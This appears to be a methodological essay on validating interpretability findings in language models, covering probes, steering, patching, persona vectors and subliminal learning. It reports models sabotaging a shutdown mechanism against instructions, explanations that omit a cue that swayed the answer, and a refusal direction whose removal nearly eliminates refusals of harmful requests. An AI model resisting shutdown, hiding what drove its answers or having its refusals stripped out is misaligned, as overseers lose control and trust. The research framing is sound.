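Outsiders can't record GPT-4o's activations, so suppose that an open model also rates Putin in line with its essay. A researcher could examine this model with a probe, a small classifier that receives the model's activations, but not the text, and predicts a label. The researcher runs the model on many labeled texts, records the activations at one layer, trains the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a probe for truth, whose training data would pair the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" with the label "true".

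To study the essay effect, the researcher could train a probe on texts that approve or disapprove of other people, then apply it just before the model rates Putin. If the probe indicated more approval after a favorable essay, it would be hard to explain the ratings as a habit of using seven-point scales. But the probe might only be detecting the tone of the essay, which is still in the conversation.

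Even an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a probe that can predict from one layer whether a model will refuse a request. Information about refusal is available at that layer, but the layer might have no influence on refusal, because something earlier in the network could affect both the layer's activity and the refusal.

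Steering tests for influence by changing the activations. The researcher averages the activations from answers that show a trait, subtracts the average from answers that don't, and adds the resulting direction to the activations while the model writes. In the version that Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use, the activation h at the chosen layer becomes

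h + cμ(v/|v|),

where v is the direction, |v| its length, μ the typical length of an activation at that layer and c the strength of the steering. With c = 0.5, the researcher adds a vector half as long as a typical activation.

If steering toward approval raises Putin's rating, the added vector caused the rise, but the essay may raise the rating through a different mechanism. A better test of the essay's mechanism is to remove the activation's component along that vector and check whether the essay's effect shrinks.

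Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to sentences like the one about Mary and John in Dahiya and Blondin's study, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. In a second prompt the other name is repeated, so the right answer changes. They copied the outputs of a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) from the second run into the first, and counted the patch as a success if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. For the essay effect, a researcher could copy activations from a run with a favorable essay into one with a control essay. If the rating rose, the components whose activations were copied may be part of how the essay influences the rating.

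Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper with the short title *Position*, list assumptions behind such a conclusion. The copied activations must not activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and the score must capture the property of interest. A claim to have found the whole circuit also assumes that no other components contribute. They cite work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues in which patching changed behavior as expected, but through a different direction from the one the researchers meant to test. None of the ten interpretability papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section stating its assumptions, though they picked the papers by hand and don't claim that the sample is representative.

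### How behavior gets into an internal measure

Suppose the researcher trains a probe on activations from 1,000 runs, using the model's ratings of Putin as labels. In 100 of those runs, the rating was high only because of the cue about which essay the requesters wanted. A probe that learned to detect both approval and the cue could match all 1,000 labels. It would then repeat the ratings' 100 errors, so the two methods would lack reliability independence.

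A direction built from contrasting prompts depends on their wording. *Steering at the Source* (2026) prints the prompts behind one "evil" direction. One set casts the model as an evil assistant whose answers show malice, and the other casts it as a helpful assistant concerned with human wellbeing. The difference between the average activations for the two sets will include cruelty, but probably also unhelpfulness and the theatrical voice of a fictional villain. The researcher also chose the category "evil" before examining any activations, and the method will usually return some direction for any category chosen.

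*PERSONA* (2026) reports that directions for personality traits still worked well when different language models wrote the contrasting prompts. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on one prompt writer's quirks. The check is similar to testing a set of paraphrases, because the new writers still contrasted the presence of a trait with its absence.

A grader can also introduce a shared error. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started with 240 traits and kept those for which a judge scored the answers to encouraging and discouraging prompts at least 50 points apart on a 100-point scale. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a language model to discard individual answers that didn't show the intended trait. Filtering is sensible because a direction computed from failed examples would be mostly noise. But if the judge mistakes bluntness for malice, the filter will select blunt answers and the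 direction will partly represent bluntness. The same judge will then score the steered answers as malicious, so the steering experiment will seem to confirm that the direction represents malice.

### Making the test more independent

Researchers should test a measure in situations that differ from those used to build it and that separate the intended concept from rival concepts. Friedman and Duede describe a truth probe that did well on affirmative statements but failed on negated ones. They also note that a probe trained on true and false statements might be detecting whether experts widely believe a statement. Testing the probe on statements that are true but widely disbelieved might reveal this, but testing it on more statements of the original kind wouldn't.

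An internal measure also needs a control that matches everything except the property in question. Adding any large vector to a model's activations may change its answers, so the minimum comparison is a random vector of the same length. A stricter control is a vector computed in the same way from the original examples, but with their labels shuffled. If that vector works almost as well as the real one, the effect comes from the procedure or the examples, not the property.

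Finally, the researcher should fix the layer, the strength and the scoring before observing the behavior. A model with 32 layers and ten possible strengths allows 320 versions of the experiment. If steering had no effect, about 16 of them would still be significant at the usual 0.05 level. For the essay effect, the researcher could measure approval in the activations after the essay and write down which runs should produce high ratings before letting the model answer.

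### Persona vectors

Persona vectors may provide agreement that meets these requirements. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as directions built from descriptions of traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Other researchers have since tested the method on more models and traits.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They combined 20 prompts with five ways of inducing each trait and built the vector from the resulting continuations. They then steered the model on 20 separate prompts that didn't mention the trait and sampled ten continuations of each. A language model scored every continuation from 0 to 100.

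Both controls had effects near zero, while the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times larger. At the same strength, steering with the real vectors raised the sycophancy score by as much as 42.5 points, while the random and scrambled directions usually lowered it. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the trait labels and not merely on disturbing the model.

A vector for evil, built from descriptions of a character, raised the evil score by 11.2 points in new descriptions, 21.5 in dialogue and 6.7 in stories, from starting scores below 2. The results therefore don't depend on one text format, although a language model scored the text in all three.

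Two people checked the judge and agreed with it 91 percent of the time. However, they compared pairs in which the judge had rated one answer below 20 and the other above 70, so their agreement shows only that the judge can distinguish clear cases. It is weaker evidence about the judge's ratings near 50, the threshold used to select answers for the vector.

Vectors taken after only 0.22 percent of training still steered the finished model to some extent. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. This is much closer than two random directions would be, but it means quite different directions can produce the same trait. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify a single direction as the model's own representation of evil. The evil and impolite vectors also changed in parallel during training, so they may not measure separate traits, which is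 a question of discriminant validity. Scoring the evil-steered answers for impoliteness would show how much the two measures overlap.

Most of these results reappeared in a second model, Apertus-8B. One exception was that evil vectors from all but its latest checkpoints had almost no effect on the version trained to follow instructions.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in two models. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points, and steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

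These categories partly reflect what the method can measure. A trait that starts near the top of the scale has little room to rise, whatever the vector represents. The standard procedure produced no evil vector for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil examples, which left nothing to average. This doesn't show that the model lacks an internal representation of evil. gpt-oss-20b also judged both models' answers, including its own. Zeng and colleagues compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in a third model and found similar trends. That is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves most of the 53 traits unchecked.

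Neither group tested whether the vectors could predict unsteered answers in advance. *Neural Transparency* (2025) comes closer to such a test. A language model wrote new system prompts that called for a trait at five levels, and activation along the persona vector rose with the level. But the model being measured had just processed those instructions, so the activation may reflect what the prompt asks for rather than how the model will behave.

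By the requirements above, the evidence for persona vectors is strong on matched controls for four traits and fairly strong on new situations for one, but the studies don't test a prediction made in advance. They support the claim that the vectors can change how strongly a model expresses a trait. Other evidence is needed to show that a model ordinarily expresses the trait through the same direction.

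### A cue that explanations leave out

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When Eftekharizadeh asked the models why they had chosen it, they seldom mentioned the expert.

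The model may omit the cue because it constructs its explanation from the answer alone, or the cue may influence the explanation without appearing in it. Both produce the same text, so Eftekharizadeh looked for the cue's influence in the activations.

The first method was a search for a small set of components responsible for the cue's effect on the explanation. In one group of questions, the top components had 2.42 times the effect of a random set. In an independent group, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the required 2, and the effect was also too small relative to its variation. The apparent concentration of the effect in a few components could have come from components that matter for writing any text.

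Eftekharizadeh next patched activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the model's next-word probabilities by 0.194, but activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189. Almost all the effect came from inserting outside activations, regardless of the cue in the run they came from, so the shift is weak evidence that the explanation draws on the earlier computation.

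The last method used a direction in the model's activations that represented which option the expert had named. This direction reconstructed the relevant activation differences with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Eftekharizadeh then removed or replaced the activation along this direction and compared the effect with that of changing the cue itself.

| Model | Rise in choosing the cued option (points) | Explanations that mention the cue | R² | Largest clear effect, as a share of actually changing the cue | Outcome |
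|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% | 0.94 | None | Fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% | 0.96 | 0.28% | Fails the scrambled-label control |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% | 0.97 | About 0.01% | Fails |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 1.8% or less | 0.94 | 0.05% | Passes, with unequal edits |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the most instructive case, the direction had a larger effect than random directions matched to the typical pattern of the model's activations. Many researchers would have run no further controls. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the cue labels and repeated the whole procedure, the new direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The edits were of similar size, so a larger change to the model doesn't explain this result.

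Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added later, met the criterion for one type of intervention. But in that comparison, the edit along the real direction was roughly 3 times as large as the one along the scrambled direction and 12 times as large as the one along the random direction. This difference in edit size could explain the larger effect.

These failures don't show that the cue has no effect on the explanations. The original question, including the expert's opinion, was still in the prompt when the model wrote its explanation, so the cue could have influenced the explanation without passing through the one position that Eftekharizadeh edited. The experiment also changed both which option the expert named and, because the answer stayed fixed, whether the expert agreed with the model. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the experiments haven't established an influence of the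 cue on the explanation.

### What a finite experiment can certify

Whether more data would settle such a question depends on which rival mechanisms the experiment can distinguish. He and colleagues express this as a single quantity, the information distance D*. It is the average evidence that each trial of the best available experiment provides against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. If the researcher accepts a probability α of certifying a false claim, the expected number of trials is at least

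ln(1/α)/D*.

For α = 0.05, the numerator is about 3. A claim with a D* of 0.01 therefore needs at least 300 trials on average, and one with a D* of 0.0001 needs at least 30,000. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

In one constructed case, behavior leaves D* at exactly zero. The case compares two small networks, one with loops, so its units influence each other, and one that passes signals along a chain. The two behave identically in the input and output observable at a certain delay. But their integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole, is 0.28 bits for the first and zero for the second. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 between them after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four trials.

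He and colleagues then used patching to find the smallest set of components that carries the answer to a task. They trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. To succeed more than 90 percent of the time, patching needed two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The number of components also varied among three language models from one family, which all recalled capital cities with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion weights needed two attention heads, while the smaller and larger models each needed three.

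The difference between two heads and three may be less significant than it sounds. If the best pair succeeds 89 percent of the time in one model and 91 percent in another, a 90 percent threshold gives the models different circuit sizes although they hardly differ. He and colleagues discuss this problem and show that claims near the threshold take many trials to certify, since halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the number of trials. They also found that estimating success on 100 prompts, the usual practice, led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time.

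Their tests of larger models come closest to predicting results in advance, as the requirement demands. In seven models with up to 7.6 billion weights, they used a search and a pilot to propose sets of heads, then registered each claim and the number of interventions it should take before running the main test. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89 percent of them. The high success rate isn't surprising, because the pilot had already suggested which claims were likely to be true. Their accuracy in predicting the number of interventions is more impressive, because it indicates that researchers can tell beforehand whether an experiment is large enough.

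They also identified directions that control refusal in five models. Removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from between 65 and 91 percent to at most 1.4 percent. Adding it made the models refuse at least 94.5 percent of harmless requests. Together these results are much stronger evidence than a successful probe, but by Joshi and colleagues' standards, a researcher still could not call such a direction *the* refusal mechanism or assume that it controls refusal for untested kinds of prompts.

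### The case for starting from behavior

Friedman and Duede think researchers rely too heavily on internal methods, which they consider too fragile to show whether a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. They worry partly that researchers find the concepts they set out to look for. In one experiment, a small model learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes gave very different results when researchers labeled the squares as black or white than when they labeled them as the current player's or the opponent's.

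Their main objection is that probes can't rule out alternatives that philosophers normally distinguish by behavior. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as true for a practical purpose, without necessarily believing it. Acceptance and belief both guide what people do and fit with their other commitments, so a probe for one might equally detect the other. Varying the circumstances can separate them, because acceptance changes with the practical stakes while belief responds to evidence. A model that rates Putin favorably after an essay could be asked to advise a diplomat for whom a mistake would have serious consequences. If the favorable view disappeared, it would look more like acceptance.

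Friedman and Duede compare the study of language models to neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody could discover flight by studying a feather in isolation. Scientists have to know that birds fly before they can ask what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede similarly want researchers to vary a model's instructions, conversation history and tools, and to use severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail.

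This is a good argument against drawing conclusions from a narrow set of sentences, but a weaker one against internal measures. A researcher could record activations while raising the stakes or changing the evidence, then check which of these changes the internal measure tracks. Friedman and Duede allow for this. They say that designing suitable data for such a probe is a research task in itself, and they want to combine internal methods with behavioral tests.

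The strongest reply is that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. He and colleagues constructed two small networks that are indistinguishable at one delay. An experimenter might tell them apart by observing the output at another delay, but He and colleagues prove that, for any delay the experimenter chooses, a network with loops has a counterpart without loops that behaves identically. More varied behavioral tests can therefore rule out some rival mechanisms but never all of them. The same problem arises in a realistic setting in Eftekharizadeh's experiment, where reading more explanations that omit the cue wouldn't reveal whether the cue had influenced them.

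When rival explanations predict different behavior, as many do, a behavioral test is often easier to interpret than an internal measure. For the essay effect, one such test is to change who wrote the essay. Internal measures are most valuable when the remaining explanations predict the same answers in every situation researchers can arrange.

### One behavior, several mechanisms

Behavior and internal measures can disagree because the internal measure is poor or because models produce the same behavior in different ways. A researcher might identify the components behind the essay effect in one model, patch the corresponding components in another and find no change. The second model's ratings would still have followed its essay. Similarly, all 30 of the small networks detect odd numbers of ones, even though they don't all need the same number of units to carry the answer.

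A stable phenomenon can have several mechanisms. If the essay effect did, a theory might still explain why different kinds of training all lead models to rate people in line with the descriptions they have just given, but it couldn't treat a circuit found in one model as the explanation for the effect in the others.

The difference between mechanisms would matter most to someone trying to change the behavior. Suppose one model's ratings follow its essays because favorable text makes further favorable text more likely, while another model learned the pattern from accounts of dissonance experiments. Removing those accounts from the training data would eliminate the effect in the second model but not in the first.

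## What to conclude when the measures disagree

A probe might indicate that a model approves of Putin more after a favorable essay while its ratings of him stay the same. Or the ratings might follow the essay while an encyclopedia entry doesn't. Stegenga (2009) argued in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that conflicts like these are usual in science and that robustness analysis doesn't help with them.

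### Conflict without a rule

Stegenga grants that agreement between independent methods is often good evidence. But he thinks philosophers overestimate how often methods agree, because they study successes such as Perrin's work on Avogadro's number. In difficult cases the results conflict, and scientists have no accepted way to weigh them.

His example is the spread of influenza. Clinicians generally believed that it spread over short distances by contact and large droplets, because outbreaks seldom scattered widely and hospital staff rarely caught it unless they gave patients close care. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air. They cited a map of infections on a grounded airplane, 1960s experiments in which prisoners breathed the virus through filters, and mathematical models of sneezes. Health authorities had to choose between cheap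 surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. The British guideline of 2007 appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how the evidence was weighed.

Bayes's theorem provides a rule for combining conflicting results if the methods' error rates are known. For a method with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a negative result has a ratio of 1/4. If two independent methods with these rates disagree, the odds that the effect is genuine stay the same. If the method with the positive result instead had a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, its ratio would be 19, and the combined ratio would be 4.75 in favor of the effect. Stegenga's objection is therefore strongest when nobody has measured the error rates, which is the usual situation with language models.

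Stegenga also tried to extend Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem from voting to evidence. Arrow proved that no way of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, replied that combining evidence differs from combining votes in ways that make such a theorem irrelevant. One difference appears in the calculation above, which gives more weight to results from better methods, whereas Arrow's voters supply only an order of preference.

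Some philosophers nevertheless recommend a vote. Heesen and colleagues proposed in 2019 that scientists with no reason to prefer any method should accept the answer that most methods give, and choose at random in a tie. Trpin, in *Against methodological gambling*, objects to the random choice. In one of his examples, three methods each give one of three possible answers. One method is always right and the other two guess. The right answer wins the vote in 15 of 27 equally likely cases, a wrong answer wins in 6, and all three methods disagree in the other 6. Choosing at random in those last six cases adds, on average, two right answers and four wrong ones.

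Trpin recommends withholding judgment instead. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one carries a penalty of c, picking one answer in a three-way tie has an expected value of 1/3 − 2c/3, which is negative once c exceeds one half. A researcher about to build a theory on the answer should probably set the penalty higher than that. Withholding judgment is a reasonable first response to a conflict between measures, but it leaves the conflict unresolved.

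### Four explanations of a conflict

For Wimsatt, robustness analysis includes finding where a result fails and explaining why. A failure can lead scientists to recalibrate an instrument or limit a claim, and either way it guides the search for an explanation. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022), a reply to Stegenga, likewise defends robustness as an aim of inquiry. On this view, conflicting results are a reason to keep investigating until the conflict makes sense.

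Chance is the easiest explanation to check. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024), in *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, distinguish conflicts caused by isolated mistakes or random noise from persistent ones, which remain however much data each side collects. They attribute persistent conflicts mainly to bias in at least one method, though the two sides may also be asking different questions. Language models are quick to rerun, so a researcher can often rule out noise in an afternoon. A conflict that remains after reruns usually has one or more of four explanations.

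| Explanation | Test that would identify it | What the test might find for the essay effect |
|---|---|---|
| The effect was an artifact | Apply the method that found the effect where its supposed cause is absent | Ratings of Putin rise when the experimenter asks for a favorable essay but stops the model before it writes one |
| One instrument failed | Apply the method that missed the effect to a case known to contain it | A grader gives the same score to a neutral encyclopedia entry and to one written to flatter Putin |
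| Two phenomena shared a name | Check that both methods work, then look for a change that affects only one result | Raising the stakes changes the model's advice about Putin but not its rating of him |
| The effect is real within a scope condition | Keep a working method and change one condition at a time | Ratings follow the essay under one persona and stop following it when the persona is removed |

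The physicist Joseph Weber ran the test for an artifact by accident. In 1969 he claimed to have detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, because large aluminum bars in separate places vibrated at the same moments more often than chance would allow. He later compared his recordings with those from a bar at another university and again found a strong excess of simultaneous vibrations. But because of a confusion over time zones, the recordings he treated as simultaneous had been made four hours apart. No passing wave could have produced the match, so something in the analysis was creating it.

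Exposing an artifact removes the evidence for a claim but doesn't prove the claim false. Physicists eventually detected gravitational waves in 2015, using a different type of instrument. Researchers can run Weber's test on purpose by randomly pairing each of GPT-4o's ratings with an essay from a different conversation. If the analysis still finds that ratings follow essays, the analysis is faulty.

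### Answers that a parser could not read

A failed instrument caused an apparent conflict in a study of when models settle on an answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had Qwen3-4B add four numbers on a five-line form, write whether the total was even, and finish with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". Before each token of the response, they calculated

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

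where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model would continue directly with each verdict. A δ of 2 means that the model would choose yes about 88 percent of the time if those were the only two options.

They counted the model as committed from the earliest point at which δ favored its eventual answer by at least 2 and the favored answer never changed again. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the first point where a parser searching the output could read the answer. The average lead was 17.4 tokens on the original form, 19.7 with a reworded prompt, 17.2 with different words for yes and no, and 31.1 on a task that compared two sums.

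Zhang and colleagues then tried three other models. All three reproduced the effect with the original prompt, but only Qwen2.5-7B did so with the reworded one. Qwen2.5-3B and GLM-4-9B seemed to have lost the effect because the parser accepted "Final answer = yes" but rejected variants such as "line5: Final answer = yes". The prompt made this mistake likely, since its example of the answer format had "line5:" at the start of the last line, but its instructions called for a line without that label. When the researchers used a parser that accepted such labels, the effect reappeared in both models.

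This repair recovered a lead, but the result is weaker than it sounds because the definition allows a model to commit only before the parser reads its answer. Every committed run therefore has a lead of at least one token, and the average had to be positive once any run counted as committed. The share of runs with a commitment is more informative, and it was at least 97 percent in every condition for Qwen3-4B. The length of the lead is also more informative, but it was much less stable.

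In a stricter rerun with new forms, the average lead fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens in the three even-or-odd conditions and to 13.7 in the comparison task. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the layout of the forms. Unreadable answers can't explain it, because the strict parser had already read every answer in the original Qwen3-4B runs. On the original form, the line before the verdict stated whether the total was even. If the new forms kept that line, a lead of three or four tokens could mean that the model settled on its verdict only after writing "even" or "odd", which nearly determines the verdict.

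The same study shows how one name can cover two phenomena. "Commitment" could also mean that a model strongly favors an answer now, whether or not it later changes. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that counted a model as committed once δ had reached 2 in either direction and had kept the same sign over the last three available positions. On the original form, the model met these conditions almost immediately, about 43 tokens before the answer. But the favored answer matched the final one only 52 percent of the time, close to chance, because the model's preference changed sides about four times per run.

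Both measures worked, but one detects a strong preference at a given moment and the other detects a preference that lasts. On the comparison task, the early preference matched the final answer 95 percent of the time, so a researcher who had used only that task might have treated the measures as interchangeable. The gap between models' self-reports and their behavior may have a similar explanation.

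### Repairs and rescues

Changing an instrument after it gives an unwelcome result is risky, because researchers can keep changing it until it gives the result they want. A repair is legitimate if someone who didn't know how it would affect the result would also make it. The new parser meets this standard, because a person who knows nothing about δ can see that "line5: Final answer = yes" states an answer.

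The researcher should also apply the repair to every model, including those that already showed the effect. Otherwise the researcher corrects only the errors that count against the hypothesis. Parser errors can also favor it, since a parser that missed the first statement of the answer and found a later one would make the lead look longer. To check for this, people could mark where the answer first appears in a sample of outputs, without seeing the values of δ.

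Supporters of the mesosome, the supposed bacterial organelle, were less careful. As Stegenga and Menon recount, the historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued that they treated agreement between methods as evidence for the organelle but attributed conflicting results to differences in experimental setup. Experimental setup can explain agreement as well as conflict, and it explained the agreement in this case.

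### The Florida effect

A famous dispute in psychology shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change to a claim repairs it or only rescues it from contrary evidence. In 1996, John Bargh and colleagues asked people to make sentences from scrambled words. One group's words included some associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "ancient". The experimenters secretly timed participants as they left the laboratory, and this group walked more slowly. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had activated a stereotype of old age, which influenced behavior without people noticing. The finding became a classic of research on social priming.

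In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues reported that they couldn't replicate the slower walking found in an earlier study. They had doubled the number of participants, replaced the stopwatch with infrared sensors, and recruited experimenters who didn't know the purpose of the study. Participants walked more slowly only when the experimenters knew which group they belonged to. Doyen and colleagues suggested that the original experimenters' expectations had produced the effect.

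Bargh replied that the second team was "incompetent or ill-informed", criticized the journal that had published its work, and argued that small differences between the experiments could have removed the effect. The last argument is worth considering because, as Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros point out, one wrong condition is enough to make an experiment miss a subtle effect. Researchers who report a failure to find an effect should therefore show that their method would have detected it if it existed.

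But defenders of any failed finding can say the conditions were wrong. This reply becomes convincing when they name the condition and correctly predict that restoring it will bring the effect back. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros report that social priming remains controversial. Many psychologists still believe it exists, but the effects seem smaller, more dependent on circumstances and more variable between people than Bargh's study suggested.

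Research on language models can repeat the original mistake. Someone who scores encyclopedia entries about Putin while knowing which essay preceded each one may find the slant they expect. But language model researchers have a much better way to investigate small differences if the model is still available. When an original script shows an effect and a new script doesn't, they can run both on the same weights and switch half of the remaining differences back at a time. If one of ten differences is responsible, they will find it in at most four rounds.

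### Subliminal learning as a scope condition

The conditions under which an effect disappears can also be a clue to its cause. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the design. The experimenters instruct one model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats, then have it produce something unrelated, such as continuations of the number sequence 845, 778, 982. The data never mention cats. Yet when the experimenters finetune a second model, the student, on these data, it sometimes acquires the trait and names the cat as its favorite animal.

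Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also demonstrated it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma-3-4B-it, so the effect is not limited to one developer's models. But it did not appear when the teacher and student came from unrelated base models, the pretrained networks that developers adapt into finished products.

The unrelated student's failure to learn from the numbers suggested that the data carry traces of the teacher's particular weights, which affect only a student with similar weights. If the numbers had contained a coded message about cats, the unrelated student should have been able to learn from it too.

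A short calculation shows how this could happen. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On a given number sequence, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and d is

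dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²,

which is never negative. Training on the numbers therefore moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, and the trait may come along. If the student started from unrelated weights, d would have no particular meaning for it, and the argument would fail.

The calculation is simplest for a teacher that acquired its trait through training. Instructing a teacher doesn't change its weights, so the calculation covers a teacher that was only instructed if, and only if, the instruction alters its outputs much as a small change in weights would. The calculation also gives the direction in which the student moves but not how far, which fits the finding that students acquire the trait only sometimes.

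The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* states a different limit. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is an efficient form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If students acquired the trait only under LoRA, they would still really have it, because LoRA is part of how they are trained, not of how anyone measures their fondness for cats. LoRA would therefore be a scope condition, and "artifact" would be misleading in the sense used here. The calculation above doesn't depend on LoRA, so it would need an addition to explain why ordinary finetuning doesn't have the same result.

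To test this limit, a researcher could train two copies of a student model on the same numbers, one with LoRA and one by adjusting all the weights, until both fit the data equally well. Outsiders can't run this comparison on the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its finetuning service.

### Effects found in only one model

A critic might object that requiring agreement would discard effects that exist in only one model, even if millions of people use that model. If GPT-4o were the only model whose opinions shifted in response to its own essays, its users would still have reason to know about the effect.

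The objection is right about agreement across models, but robustness analysis doesn't require such agreement for every claim. A claim about GPT-4o requires several ways of detecting the effect in that model. If GPT-4o's ratings, forced choices and encyclopedia entries all follow the essay, and those of ten other models don't, the evidence supports an effect specific to GPT-4o. The negative results help establish that scope, and they make the effect more interesting to anyone looking for its cause in GPT-4o's training. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros similarly suggest that a conflict over a vague general question may end when scientists replace the question with several precise local ones.

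An effect found in only one model needs extra checks. If a researcher tests 20 models that all lack an effect, at the usual 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The researcher should therefore retest the model that stood out, with new runs and a different instrument. The cause may also lie outside the model's weights. A chat service can add hidden instructions to each conversation, and Lehr and colleagues noticed differences between accounts and between days. Running the same script through the developer's programming interface, which usually adds less text, would help show whether the effect comes from the model or the chat service.

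Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody can apply a new method to it, so researchers may never resolve a conflict between the existing results. Researchers who find an effect in one commercial model should apply several methods while it is still available.

### Fixing the checks in advance

Readers can't weigh a conflict that researchers don't report. Trpin mentions the file-drawer problem, in which negative or inconclusive results go unpublished, biasing later summaries of the evidence. Robustness checks on language models are especially vulnerable to this problem because extra checks are so easy to run.

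If ten independent methods with the error rates used above test for an effect that doesn't exist, two of them will find it on average, and the chance that at least two do is 62 percent. A researcher who reports only two successes appears to have evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16. But at least two successes would be almost certain if the effect were real, so the true ratio for getting at least two in ten attempts is only about 1/0.62, or 1.6. The full set of two positive and eight negative results has a likelihood ratio of 4² × (1/4)⁸, or 1/4,096, which is very strong evidence against the effect.

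The remedy is to choose the checks before seeing any results and to report every check. The plan should list the models, wordings, elicitation methods and scoring rules, and state which results would count as a failure. It should also include at least one check that the effect would fail if a plausible rival explanation were correct.

No plan can anticipate every fault, and few people would have foreseen the trouble with "line5:". A researcher who finds such a fault should fix it and report the results from both before and after the fix, as Zhang and colleagues did with their two parsers.

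Registration is weaker in this field than in psychology because anyone can run a language model overnight and register only the checks that it passed. A psychologist who registers a study of 500 people is unlikely to have tested them all secretly beforehand. Registering predictions about a model that hasn't been released yet would prevent this selection. For an existing model, a second laboratory could choose some of the checks and keep them secret until the first has committed to a prediction.

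## Which forms of agreement should license a theory

The case for waiting until several methods agree before building a theory rests on three premises. The first is that a theory should explain phenomena, not artifacts. The second is that agreement between independent methods is the best available way to tell the two apart. The third is that the variations researchers can run on language models are independent enough for their agreement to count. The third premise is the weakest, but the others have critics too.

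### Phenomena before theory

*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an explanation came too early. Researchers investigating self-preservation found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later traced much of this behavior to ambiguous instructions and to incentives to finish the task. A theory of how training creates a drive for self-preservation would have misattributed much of the behavior.

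According to Kuorikoski and Marchionni, scientists expect a theory to account for an effect only once they have inferred that the effect is real. From then on, explaining it counts in the theory's favor. They mention Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule that covers cases where the effect is only probable:

P(T) = P(T | real) × q + P(T | artifact) × (1 − q),

where T is the theory and q is the current probability that the effect is real. Suppose a theory of the essay effect has a probability of 50 percent if the effect is real and 10 percent if it is an artifact. With q at 50 percent, the theory has a probability of 30 percent. Two positive results from independent methods of the quality assumed earlier raise q to 94 percent and the theory to about 48 percent. Further successes of the same kind can never take it past 50 percent, because they show only that there is something to explain. A rival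 theory that explains the effect equally well gains support from them too.

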